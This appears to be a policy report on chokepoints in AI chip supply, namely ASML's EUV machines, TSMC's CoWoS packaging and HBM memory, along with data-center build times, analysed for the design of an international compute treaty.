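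ASML's monopoly lasts because a rival would have to repeat decades of learning. ASML can increase its output by about a third a year by assembling machines faster and adding cleanroom space. A rule could therefore refer to the same machines for years, but at the current rate of growth any number in it would need revision perhaps every two years.

### Export restrictions since 2019

Governments already control exports at this chokepoint. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and the Dutch government has blocked their export there since 2019, although Chinese customers had already placed orders. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer in China.

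Export controls on older machines came later. In 2022, the United States imposed broad controls on chipmaking technology. The Netherlands began to require licenses for the newest immersion DUV machines in late 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models in September 2024. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. By one estimate, they bought 70 percent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, and in the second quarter of that year China provided 49 percent of ASML's revenue, more than twice its present share. Announcing a treaty quota long before it took effect could cause the same rush.

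The Dutch rules also apply to machines already in China. ASML may not improve their alignment or raise their speed by more than 1 percent. Older machines may still be upgraded even if ASML complies. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports of gray-market upgrades to them.

The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would go further. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the bill targets immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and gives allies 150 days to align their own controls. If they refuse, the United States could restrict the equipment on its own, including spare parts and maintenance, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that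 up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The bill has not become law. Its supporters attached it to the annual defense bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad and said it might not be included. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington in the second week of December to argue against it. His government insists that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and the EU's trade commissioner wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation. If close allies can't agree on who controls ASML's exports, a wider group of states will find it hard too.

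### China's older machines and its own EUV project

Chinese chipmakers can use immersion DUV machines for some of the work that EUV machines do. They split one fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn, a method called multipatterning. At 7 nanometers this can take up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, so each wafer takes longer and yields may fall. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7-nanometer chips this way. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that SMIC relied on ASML machines China bought before the restrictions. Huawei was aiming for 600,000 of its top-model AI chips in 2026, fewer than a single EUV machine could support in the example above.

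SMIC can't expand this production indefinitely without more machines, and China has started to build its own. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) compares this with ASML's 130 a year.

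Quality is a bigger problem than quantity. The best Chinese machine comes from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei, and both SMIC and Huawei are testing it. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares the machine to a model that ASML designed in 2008. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that it relies on projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

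China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers who worked under false names, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines. It had produced EUV light but not a working chip, largely because the team could not get optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

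In October 2026, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Later that month, the start-up Langdao Silex presented a light source with 90 percent Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that its power is only 15 watts and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's sources produce several hundred watts, so exposures with this one would take tens of times longer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are futile.

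Forecasts of Chinese success differ mostly in what they count:

| Source | What has to happen | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, in Reuters | first working chips | – | 2030 |
| The bank UBS, in TrendForce | high-volume production for DUV, development for EUV | 2028–2031 | unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, by type of machine | large-scale chip production | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
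| AI Futures Project, by age of the industry | large-scale chip production | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |

AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate dates for China's lithography program. For EUV, one method treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometer chips with EUV 12 to 14 years after those machines, and adding the same interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The other method uses the 23 years between the 1997 consortium and TSMC's 5-nanometer production. Adding 23 years to 2015 or 2021, two possible starting dates for China's program, gives 2038 or 2044.

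One company's history is weak evidence, and China's situation differs from ASML's. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, and they have state funding, former ASML staff and old machines to take apart. They also have AI systems that ASML lacked, which the base rates don't account for and which AI Futures Project considers a large source of uncertainty. But their suppliers are weaker and their chipmakers less experienced. A treaty could reasonably rely on ASML's monopoly lasting into the early 2030s, but it would need a provision for a second maker after that.

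### Do export controls speed up substitution?

ASML says a blockade would accelerate China's own toolmaking, defeating its purpose, according to 快科技. ASML has an interest in making this argument because it stands to lose sales, but some independent evidence supports it. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's, and SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography companies, has sold hardly any of its 90-nanometer machines. When controls block ASML's better machines, domestic toolmakers gain the fabs they need to test their own. This has already happened with other equipment. The memory maker YMTC used to get about half its equipment from American suppliers, but since the United States restricted it in 2022, it has been moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools, TrendForce reports.

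Lithography was a state priority in China well before the export controls, according to CSIS, and SMEE's founders set out to build DUV machines in 2002. The controls deprive Chinese toolmakers of components and of the other advanced equipment they need to test a lithography machine properly. People who know the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the controls had slowed China down for years.

A ban probably does both, reducing China's chip output at once and strengthening its toolmakers later. The second effect is likely to matter most for immersion DUV, where a Chinese machine is already in testing and a complete ban would leave SMIC no alternative. It matters less for EUV, because China has had no legal access since 2019 and its motive to replace ASML is already very strong. An agreement that let China buy EUV machines under inspection would weaken that motive but not remove it, since one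 of Reuters' sources said China wants the United States entirely out of its supply chains.

### Rules that could use EUV machines

The simplest rule would be a register listing the model, owner, location and upgrades of every EUV machine. ASML could supply most of the entries because it services the machines it sells. An owner could not easily move a machine in secret, since a low-NA model is about as big as a school bus and weighs 180 tons. The Shenzhen prototype shows that owners should also have to report when they scrap or resell a machine, and that makers of EUV mirrors and light sources should have to report their customers. China would have to declare its own prototypes, which would be difficult to secure because the Shenzhen project is so secretive that it hides employees' names from one another.

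The definition should be based on performance and not mention ASML or EUV, because a rival might use another method. It could cover any machine that prints features below 20 nanometers in a single pass at more than ten wafers an hour. That would include Canon's nanoimprint machine, which prints 14-nanometer features at 80 or more wafers an hour. It would leave out electron-beam writers such as China's Xizhi, which draws 8-nanometer lines but works point by point, far too slowly for mass production. It would also leave out immersion DUV machines, although SMIC makes AI chips with them. Including them would triple the number of new machines to register each year.

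Delivery quotas would directly limit growth in EUV capacity. They should be set in wafers per hour, since a quota of 65 machines a year would allow 36 percent more capacity once machines ran at 300 wafers an hour instead of today's 220. A quota of 14,300 wafers an hour, equal to 65 machines at today's speed, would allow only 47 of the faster model. Software upgrades to machines already in fabs would have to count too. Even then, total capacity would keep growing, because a quota limits only what ASML adds each year. Because AI companies can outbid other buyers, a mild quota would mainly hurt makers of phones and memory, and one strict enough to slow AI would hurt them badly. A quota would also start late unless negotiators broke existing contracts, because ASML has sold nearly all its output for 2027 and much of 2028.

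Servicing terms could help enforce either rule. ASML would maintain and upgrade only registered machines whose owners admit inspectors, and it could resume work as soon as an owner complied. The Dutch limit on upgrades in China is a precedent, although owners with skilled engineers can partly get around such terms, as the gray market has shown. For EUV, the threat of losing service would now affect only the United States and its partners, because China has no EUV machines for ASML to service. China would gain from such a system only if it could buy these machines, which the United States has worked since 2018 to prevent.

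## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A processor die from a leading-edge fab can't run a large AI model on its own because it can hold only a tiny fraction of the model's data. A packaging plant must first join it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Since 2023, AI companies have mostly found packaging and memory harder to get than wafers.

### Why the memory sits beside the processor

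A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. Suppose they take up 100 gigabytes. An ordinary memory channel has 64 data connections and delivers about 50 gigabytes a second, so one token would take two seconds, however fast the processor was.

HBM has far more connections. Each stack of HBM4, the latest generation, has 2,048 connections, each carrying more than 11 gigabits a second, according to *Total recall*, a memory report by the investment bank William Blair. One stack therefore delivers about 2,800 gigabytes a second, and eight stacks could supply the 100 gigabytes more than 200 times a second.

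Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections for modern AI chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Because ordinary circuit boards have no room for so many fine wires, the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring.

TSMC's method is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC prints the wiring for many interposers on one silicon wafer and makes copper-filled holes in the silicon. It tests the processor dies, places the good ones on this wafer and sets the HBM stacks next to them. Thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect the dies and stacks to the wiring. TSMC then seals everything in resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and cuts the wafer into packages. Each package goes onto a substrate,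 a small board that links it to the rest of the server.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. A failed package wastes good processor dies and expensive memory. In the older version of CoWoS, 95 to 99 percent of packages work. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a newer version that has small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer, and more of these packages failed at first.

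### Why HBM needs more wafer area

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer makes copper-filled holes through memory dies, grinds the dies thinner than paper and stacks eight, twelve or more of them on a base die that communicates with the processor.

According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, and the ratio rises with each generation. The copper columns and the wide interface occupy space that could hold memory cells. Stacking also raises the risk of defects. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, only 89 percent of the stacks work.

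AI chips also need more memory with each generation. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288. If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, the memory in a single B300 uses roughly as much capacity as the memory in 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. SK Hynix confirms in The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) that prioritizing HBM limits the supply of general-purpose memory.

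### Capacity and expansion plans

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity at year-end, in wafers a month | World HBM sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | $18 billion |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | $35 billion |
| 2026 | 115,000–140,000 (estimate) | – |
| 2027 | further growth planned | – |
| 2028 | – | about $100 billion (Micron's forecast) |

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity in wafers, so these figures come from industry analysts. Epoch AI used 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. The higher range in the table is from TrendForce's *TSMC Says CoWoS Offers Industry's Largest Packaging Amid Intel EMIB Rivalry* (2026).

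Even TSMC underestimated how fast its CoWoS capacity would grow. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported in May 2024 that the company planned to increase capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. That would have roughly quadrupled capacity between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, but the latest estimates imply about a ninefold increase. For 2027, TSMC has given only a growth rate. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects CoWoS capacity to grow by an average of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. In January 2026, TSMC raised its targets for both 2026 and 2027 and decided to add a second CoWoS plant at a site in southern Taiwan, according to *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (TMTPost, 2026).

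Adding a packaging line takes one to two years. In 2023, TSMC announced that it would more than double its CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024, and it did. Packaging plants don't need EUV machines, because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the wiring on a processor. They are also cheap by TSMC's standards. The company set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget for packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, compared with 70 to 80 percent for advanced chip processes.

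Memory fabs take longer to build. SK Hynix spent two years building its M15X fab in Cheongju before the first equipment arrived in 2025, and it planned full-scale HBM production there from 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. In December 2025, Micron expected its first Idaho fab to produce wafers in mid-2027. It planned to start building a second Idaho fab in 2026 and open it by the end of 2028, and to break ground in early 2026 on a New York fab that would not add supply until 2030. These dates suggest that a memory fab takes two to four years from the start of construction, about as long as a processor fab. Micron is also building a plant in Singapore to package HBM, which it expects to contribute meaningfully to supply in 2027.

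None of the three HBM makers regularly publishes its output in gigabytes, so it has to be estimated from spending and contracts. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and customers have contracted for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung could overtake SK Hynix in HBM in 2027, and market watchers expect it to expand production of the DRAM it uses for HBM4 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*).

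HBM supply can also grow faster than new fabs open, because memory makers can move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Global HBM sales nearly doubled in value in 2025, while demand for DRAM as a whole grew by little more than 20 percent in bits. But shortages have made ordinary memory very profitable too, so AI companies can't count on outbidding everyone else. Micron expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary memory (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* ["Micron's fourth-quarter revenue hits a record"]).

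### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, named both CoWoS and HBM as limits on AI chip production in July 2023. Packaging was the tighter of the two until early 2025. Epoch AI estimates how much of each component went to the four leading American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM supply |
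|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The four companies used only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they could not get much more CoWoS packaging that way because hardly anyone else was using it.

The HBM figures make the memory shortage look more sudden than it was. In late 2024, Chinese companies were buying large amounts before American export controls took effect, which left less for the four designers. The designers' share then jumped partly because the controls had shut those buyers out. By the end of 2025, however, the shortage was real. The four designers took almost all the HBM supply, and the B300 needed far more of it than earlier chips. Epoch AI notes that some large customers have reportedly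 offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

Packaging was still scarce in 2026. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed an estimate that CoWoS supply was about 20 percent short of demand, and a month later Wei complained that packaging was limiting his customers' growth. But the same estimate projected that the shortfall would shrink to about 10 percent by the end of the year and narrow further in 2027. Memory, by contrast, is getting scarcer, and SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the shortage to worsen before it eases (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Memory was therefore probably the tighter limit by late 2026, though by a smaller margin than the 2025 figures suggest.

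Epoch AI expects advanced wafer capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Nvidia's Rubin chips compete with phone processors for capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

### How long the shortages last

Forecasts for memory supply differ by several years. SK Hynix says the shortage could last through 2030. Micron said in mid-2026 that supply would improve gradually in 2028, but that it couldn't tell when supply would catch up with demand. It blamed long construction times, a lack of skilled workers, permits and energy supply. Samsung also expects shortages to persist (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

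All three companies gain from such forecasts, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts at high prices. The contracts are better evidence. By mid-2026, Micron had signed 16 that oblige customers to pay for fixed volumes, mostly until the end of 2030. These cover about a fifth of its DRAM, so some large buyers are willing to bet on strong demand until then.

*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worry that record spending on AI data centers will end in oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. A glut by 2028 is plausible because several new fabs will be adding output by then, and there would be too much memory if AI companies cut their orders at the same time. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects the shortage to outlast 2027 in some segments but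 not to continue indefinitely. It also says that memory makers have deliberately held back expansion, though very high profits could change that.

In July 2024, MacroPolo warned that the market for high-bandwidth memory might peak sooner than expected, but sales have since grown strongly.

On this evidence, the acute packaging shortage lasted about two years, from 2023 to early 2025, and a milder one followed. The memory shortage began in 2025 and will probably last three to six years. ASML was already the only seller of EUV machines when chipmakers began using them for commercial production in 2019, and it will probably remain the only one into the 2030s. Since the first two are shortages and the third is a monopoly, it is better to compare how soon new suppliers can enter than how long each lasts. New suppliers have already entered packaging, where TSMC's partners are adding 50,000 to 60,000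 CoWoS wafers a month, which would be about 30 percent of the industry's capacity. HBM still comes almost entirely from three companies, and a newcomer needs years to learn how to make it. Packaging is therefore clearly a shorter-lived chokepoint than EUV. Whether the same is true of HBM depends mostly on how quickly Chinese companies catch up.

### Ways around CoWoS and HBM

Intel is TSMC's most serious rival in packaging. Its method, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges into the substrate and so needs no large interposer. Companies measure package size in multiples of the reticle, the largest area a standard lithography machine can expose at once (about 858 square millimeters). TrendForce reports that a new version of EMIB can already exceed six reticles and that Intel is aiming for more than 12 by 2028. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for that year.

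Packages of that size fit badly on a round wafer. A square interposer of 14 reticles would measure about 110 millimeters on each side, and only three would fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. TSMC is therefore developing a version of CoWoS that uses rectangular panels instead.

Designers can also use less HBM. Reading a user's prompt takes a lot of computation but relatively little memory bandwidth, while writing the answer needs much more. Nvidia has therefore designed a chip for reading prompts, Rubin CPX, that uses GDDR7, the cheaper memory in graphics cards. Operators also routinely save HBM by moving the stored context of a conversation to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, as *Scaling the memory wall* (2025) describes. Cerebras, a Californian company, avoids both HBM and CoWoS by making a processor the size of a whole wafer, with its working memory on the same silicon. None of these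 methods has ended the HBM shortage, but they would become more attractive if a treaty restricted HBM.

### China's stockpile and its own HBM

In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, including stacks made in South Korea. The rule defines HBM by bandwidth per square millimeter and sets the threshold low enough to cover every generation then in production, so the definition does not become outdated when faster HBM appears.

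The timing of the restrictions was less successful. They took effect at the end of December, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month, worth about $1.4 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so seven million would be enough for 1.75 million of these chips, or 875,000 of a larger model with eight. Huawei's 2026 target for its top model was 600,000. One month of stockpiling may therefore have delayed the effect of the controls by more than a year, as Chinese purchases of immersion DUV machines had done before.

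After that, China's access fell sharply. Epoch AI estimates that HBM going to buyers other than the four American designers dropped from $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about $940 million in the first quarter of 2025.

China's own HBM was far behind in 2025. *Scaling the memory wall* named mass production of HBM2 by CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, as the milestone to watch in the first half of that year. HBM2 is the second generation, and HBM4 is the sixth. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* lists Chinese producers among the companies investing heavily in new memory capacity. CXMT may also benefit from the memory shortage. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that some American technology companies and legislators want to use Chinese-made memory to relieve it. Purchases from CXMT would help pay for its factories while it tries to make HBM.

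### Rules at the packaging stage

Packaging is the first stage at which inspectors can easily recognize an AI chip, because a processor with HBM beside it is almost always meant for AI. A treaty could require every packaging firm to report how many such packages it completes, for which customers, and with how many processor dies and gigabytes of HBM in each. Package counts alone would soon be misleading, because the package TSMC plans for 2028 is to hold about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks, while a B300 has two dies and eight stacks. The rule would also have to cover Chinese firms and packages made on panels or with Intel's bridges, so the treaty should define a package by its contents rather than how it is made. Processors like Cerebras's would need a separate entry.

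An inspector who counted chips at this stage would include those missing from sales figures. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025, and American export restrictions had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April of that year.

Memory makers could also report their deliveries, which would let inspectors check the packaging firms. Every HBM stack must end up in a package, in storage or in the scrap. If the numbers don't match, someone is hoarding memory or packaging chips in secret. Public data are not accurate enough for this check. Epoch AI puts AMD's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 55,000 wafers and JP Morgan puts it at 52,000, but for Google's chips Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, possibly because the bank includes other customers of Broadcom, Google's partner.

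Reports from packaging plants would give only about eight weeks' notice before chips ship. Memory contracts would give much more, since SK Hynix has already committed over half of its capacity for the next two years. The companies would want strict confidentiality, as foundries would for their order books.

American officials already consider capacity at this stage when they license exports. To sell H200s to China, a company must show that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests checking this by converting the exported chips into the HBM, packaging and wafers they use.

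A treaty could also cap HBM production for AI chips. This would hurt other industries less than a quota on EUV machines, because manufacturers could use the wafer capacity for each gigabyte of HBM to make about three gigabytes of ordinary memory instead. At present, South Korea and the United States could enforce such a cap together. The cap would become less effective as designers learned to do without HBM and Chinese production grew, so it should expire after perhaps three years unless the parties renew it. The reporting duty needs no expiry date, because inspectors can count chips whether or not memory is scarce.

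## How fast AI data centers are built

A finished AI chip is useless until someone installs it in a building with enough power and cooling. Developers put up such buildings much faster than foundries build fabs. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, began clearing land beside a warehouse in Memphis. Less than eight months later, it was running a cluster there with the computing power of 278,000 H100s.

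### From cleared land to a running cluster

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of electricity. American authorities typically require building and water permits, as well as an air quality permit because backup diesel generators pollute the air. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals for sites above 100 megawatts in six months. Plans often change at this stage or soon after. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, and that the town of Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers after work on another OpenAI site had begun there. Announcements are therefore a poor guide to future capacity.

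Crews then clear the land and put up the shell. They install cooling units and backup generators outside it, along with a substation that links the site to the grid. The cooling units are large because one rack of 72 Nvidia processors uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Workers install wiring and pipes in the halls, bring in the racks and connect them to the network. The last step is commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment together.

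Most of these steps overlap, because a large site consists of several similar buildings that crews start a few months apart. The best-documented case is Abilene, where Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes the site from above on September 26, 2025. Building 1 was running, and trucks still surrounded Building 2. Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had only a finished roof. Five gas turbines stood nearby, and five more were under construction.

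Work inside each building also overlaps. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, three months before the fit-out of Building 1 was due to end. About 3,000 people were working on the site that summer. The project also had a head start because a substation from 2022 could already supply the first two buildings.

### Epoch AI's database

Much of the public evidence on build times comes from a database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025. Epoch AI looks for three dates at each site. The first is the start of construction, when satellite images or permits first show land clearing. The second is the start of operation, when a building begins to draw power for computing. Outsiders can rarely see this happen, so Epoch AI assumes that it happens 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The third is when the site's total power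 reaches one gigawatt. This total includes cooling and other overhead, which usually add 20 to 40 percent to the power used by the computing hardware ("IT power").

The 150 days look too short for the largest sites. Building 4 at Abilene had its roof by late September 2025, but an Oracle post implied that the building was not yet in operation on April 22, 2026, 208 days later. For a Stargate site at Shackelford in Texas, Epoch AI now allows six months after the official end of construction, which comes well after the roof is finished.

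The choice of starting date matters even more. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle, Indiana, began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI saw land clearing there in February 2024 and estimates that the seven buildings began operating 16 months later, in June 2025. Abilene's first buildings also took 16 months from land clearing. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for Abilene because it counts from when the walls began to go up. Company announcements tend to use the later starting date.

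### One gigawatt, projected and reached

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that AI data centers take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. No AI data center had reached a gigawatt when it was published, so every figure depended on a projected finish date. Epoch AI expected five sites to reach that capacity by July 2026.

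This can be checked against its later pages on *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Meta Prometheus* and Abilene. They list IT power, so the last column below adds the overhead.

| Site | Land clearing | First AI capacity | 1 GW, as projected in November 2025 | 1 GW, by later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
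| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 (borderline) | not reached (0.8–0.9 GW) |
| Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | October 2025 | May 2026 | first half of 2027 or July (projection) |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) |

None of the five data centers met its date. New Carlisle was two months late, which is within Epoch AI's margin of error of three months either way for the largest sites. Colossus 2 was about four months late, and so was Abilene if its last two buildings started in November. Oracle confirmed in September that six of Abilene's eight buildings had started, totaling about 0.9 gigawatts, but gave no date for the other two.

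Meta's Prometheus is much further behind, but part of the gap comes from a correction. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five ordinary data centers and a tent from its estimate in April 2026, after an industry expert said they weren't for AI.

The three sites that have probably passed a gigawatt took about 16, 25 and 29 months from land clearing, all longer than the 12 months xAI had projected for Colossus 2. Even the slowest took less time than a new leading-edge fab, which needs three to five years to reach full output by Wei's figures.

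Projections for sites still under construction have also slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts in Wisconsin by late 2027. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projected about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power there, or roughly 2.7 with overhead, in the second quarter of 2028. Rules based on published completion dates should allow for several months of delay.

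### Reused buildings and tents

The most famous build time is that of Colossus, xAI's first Memphis cluster. On September 2, 2024, Musk posted that his team had brought it online in 122 days from start to finish, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet bolsters Colossus prowess*. NVIDIA gave the same figure for the facility and the supercomputer together, and said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

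Neither company said when the 122 days began. They don't include building a shell, because xAI put the cluster in a disused appliance factory (Data Centre Magazine, *Top 10*). Fortune (2024) reports that xAI also took some chips that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, had already received, so it didn't have to wait for all of them. Still, 100,000 H100s in four months was remarkably fast, and xAI had reportedly heard that the job would take two years.

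| | Colossus | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | disused factory | warehouse, plus cleared land beside it | bare land |
| Time to first cluster or building | 122 days | under 8 months | 16 months |
| Its capacity in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 278,000 | 127,000 |
| Latest IT power | 340 MW | 1,246 MW | 824 MW |

Using an existing building saves most of a year at the start, but it doesn't explain why Colossus 2 kept growing so fast. Over the whole build, xAI has added about 59 megawatts of IT power a month there, more than twice the rate at Abilene. It has also kept buying buildings. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reveals plan to expand xAI's 'Colossus' data center* (2025) reports that it bought a third in December 2025. At Lordstown, the reused site is attractive because the old Foxconn plant already has a substation.

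Meta has housed part of Prometheus in weatherproof tents, which are cheaper than a warehouse. The power and cooling modules are prefabricated and arrive nearly ready to connect. Meta also left out the backup diesel generators (Data Centre Magazine, 2026), accepting a higher risk of outages in return for speed.

Meta's tents went up quickly. Meta began clearing land for five of them in June 2025, and all five had roofs by January 2026. By late August, these five and seven others next to them looked finished, but none had power. Epoch AI expected six of the twelve to start at the end of November 2026, when their gas plant was due. The other six may stand idle until July 2028 because their power plant won't be ready sooner. Building the shell a few months faster helps little when power takes that long to arrive.

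### Growth of the largest site

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The largest was Colossus 2, followed by New Carlisle, Abilene and Prometheus.

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth per year. The trend rests on ten data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their margins of error, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Epoch AI found that the IT power of the largest site doubled more slowly, every ten months, because better chips provide more computing for the same power. The two rates imply that computing per megawatt at the largest sites grows about 40 percent a year.

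In June, Epoch AI also expected a pause, with no site meaningfully exceeding the capacity of Colossus 2, then about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. After that, it expected sites in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and in Louisiana, with more than three million each, to bring the record back to its trend. No other site has overtaken Colossus 2 so far, but Colossus 2 itself had grown by a third by the end of November. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027.

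The catch-up may also come later than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in late November, shows the Louisiana site still under construction and dates its full capacity of 5.2 million H100-equivalents to the last quarter of 2029. A year or so of slower growth would help negotiators, but it would result from the schedules of a few projects, and a single company could end it by building faster.

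### Construction times and treaty times

The EU needed about 40 months to get the AI Act from proposal to entry into force. At the pace of Colossus 2, xAI could have built two one-gigawatt sites in a row in that time, starting each from land clearing. If the record for computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would rise about fifty-fold in 40 months, or sixteen-fold at the low end of Epoch AI's range. A treaty that listed the data centers that were largest when talks began would probably miss most of the important ones by the time it applied.

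A company that expected a limit on new sites could also start clearing land when talks opened and have its data center running before an agreement was signed. Chinese buyers similarly stockpiled memory chips and lithography machines ahead of export controls.

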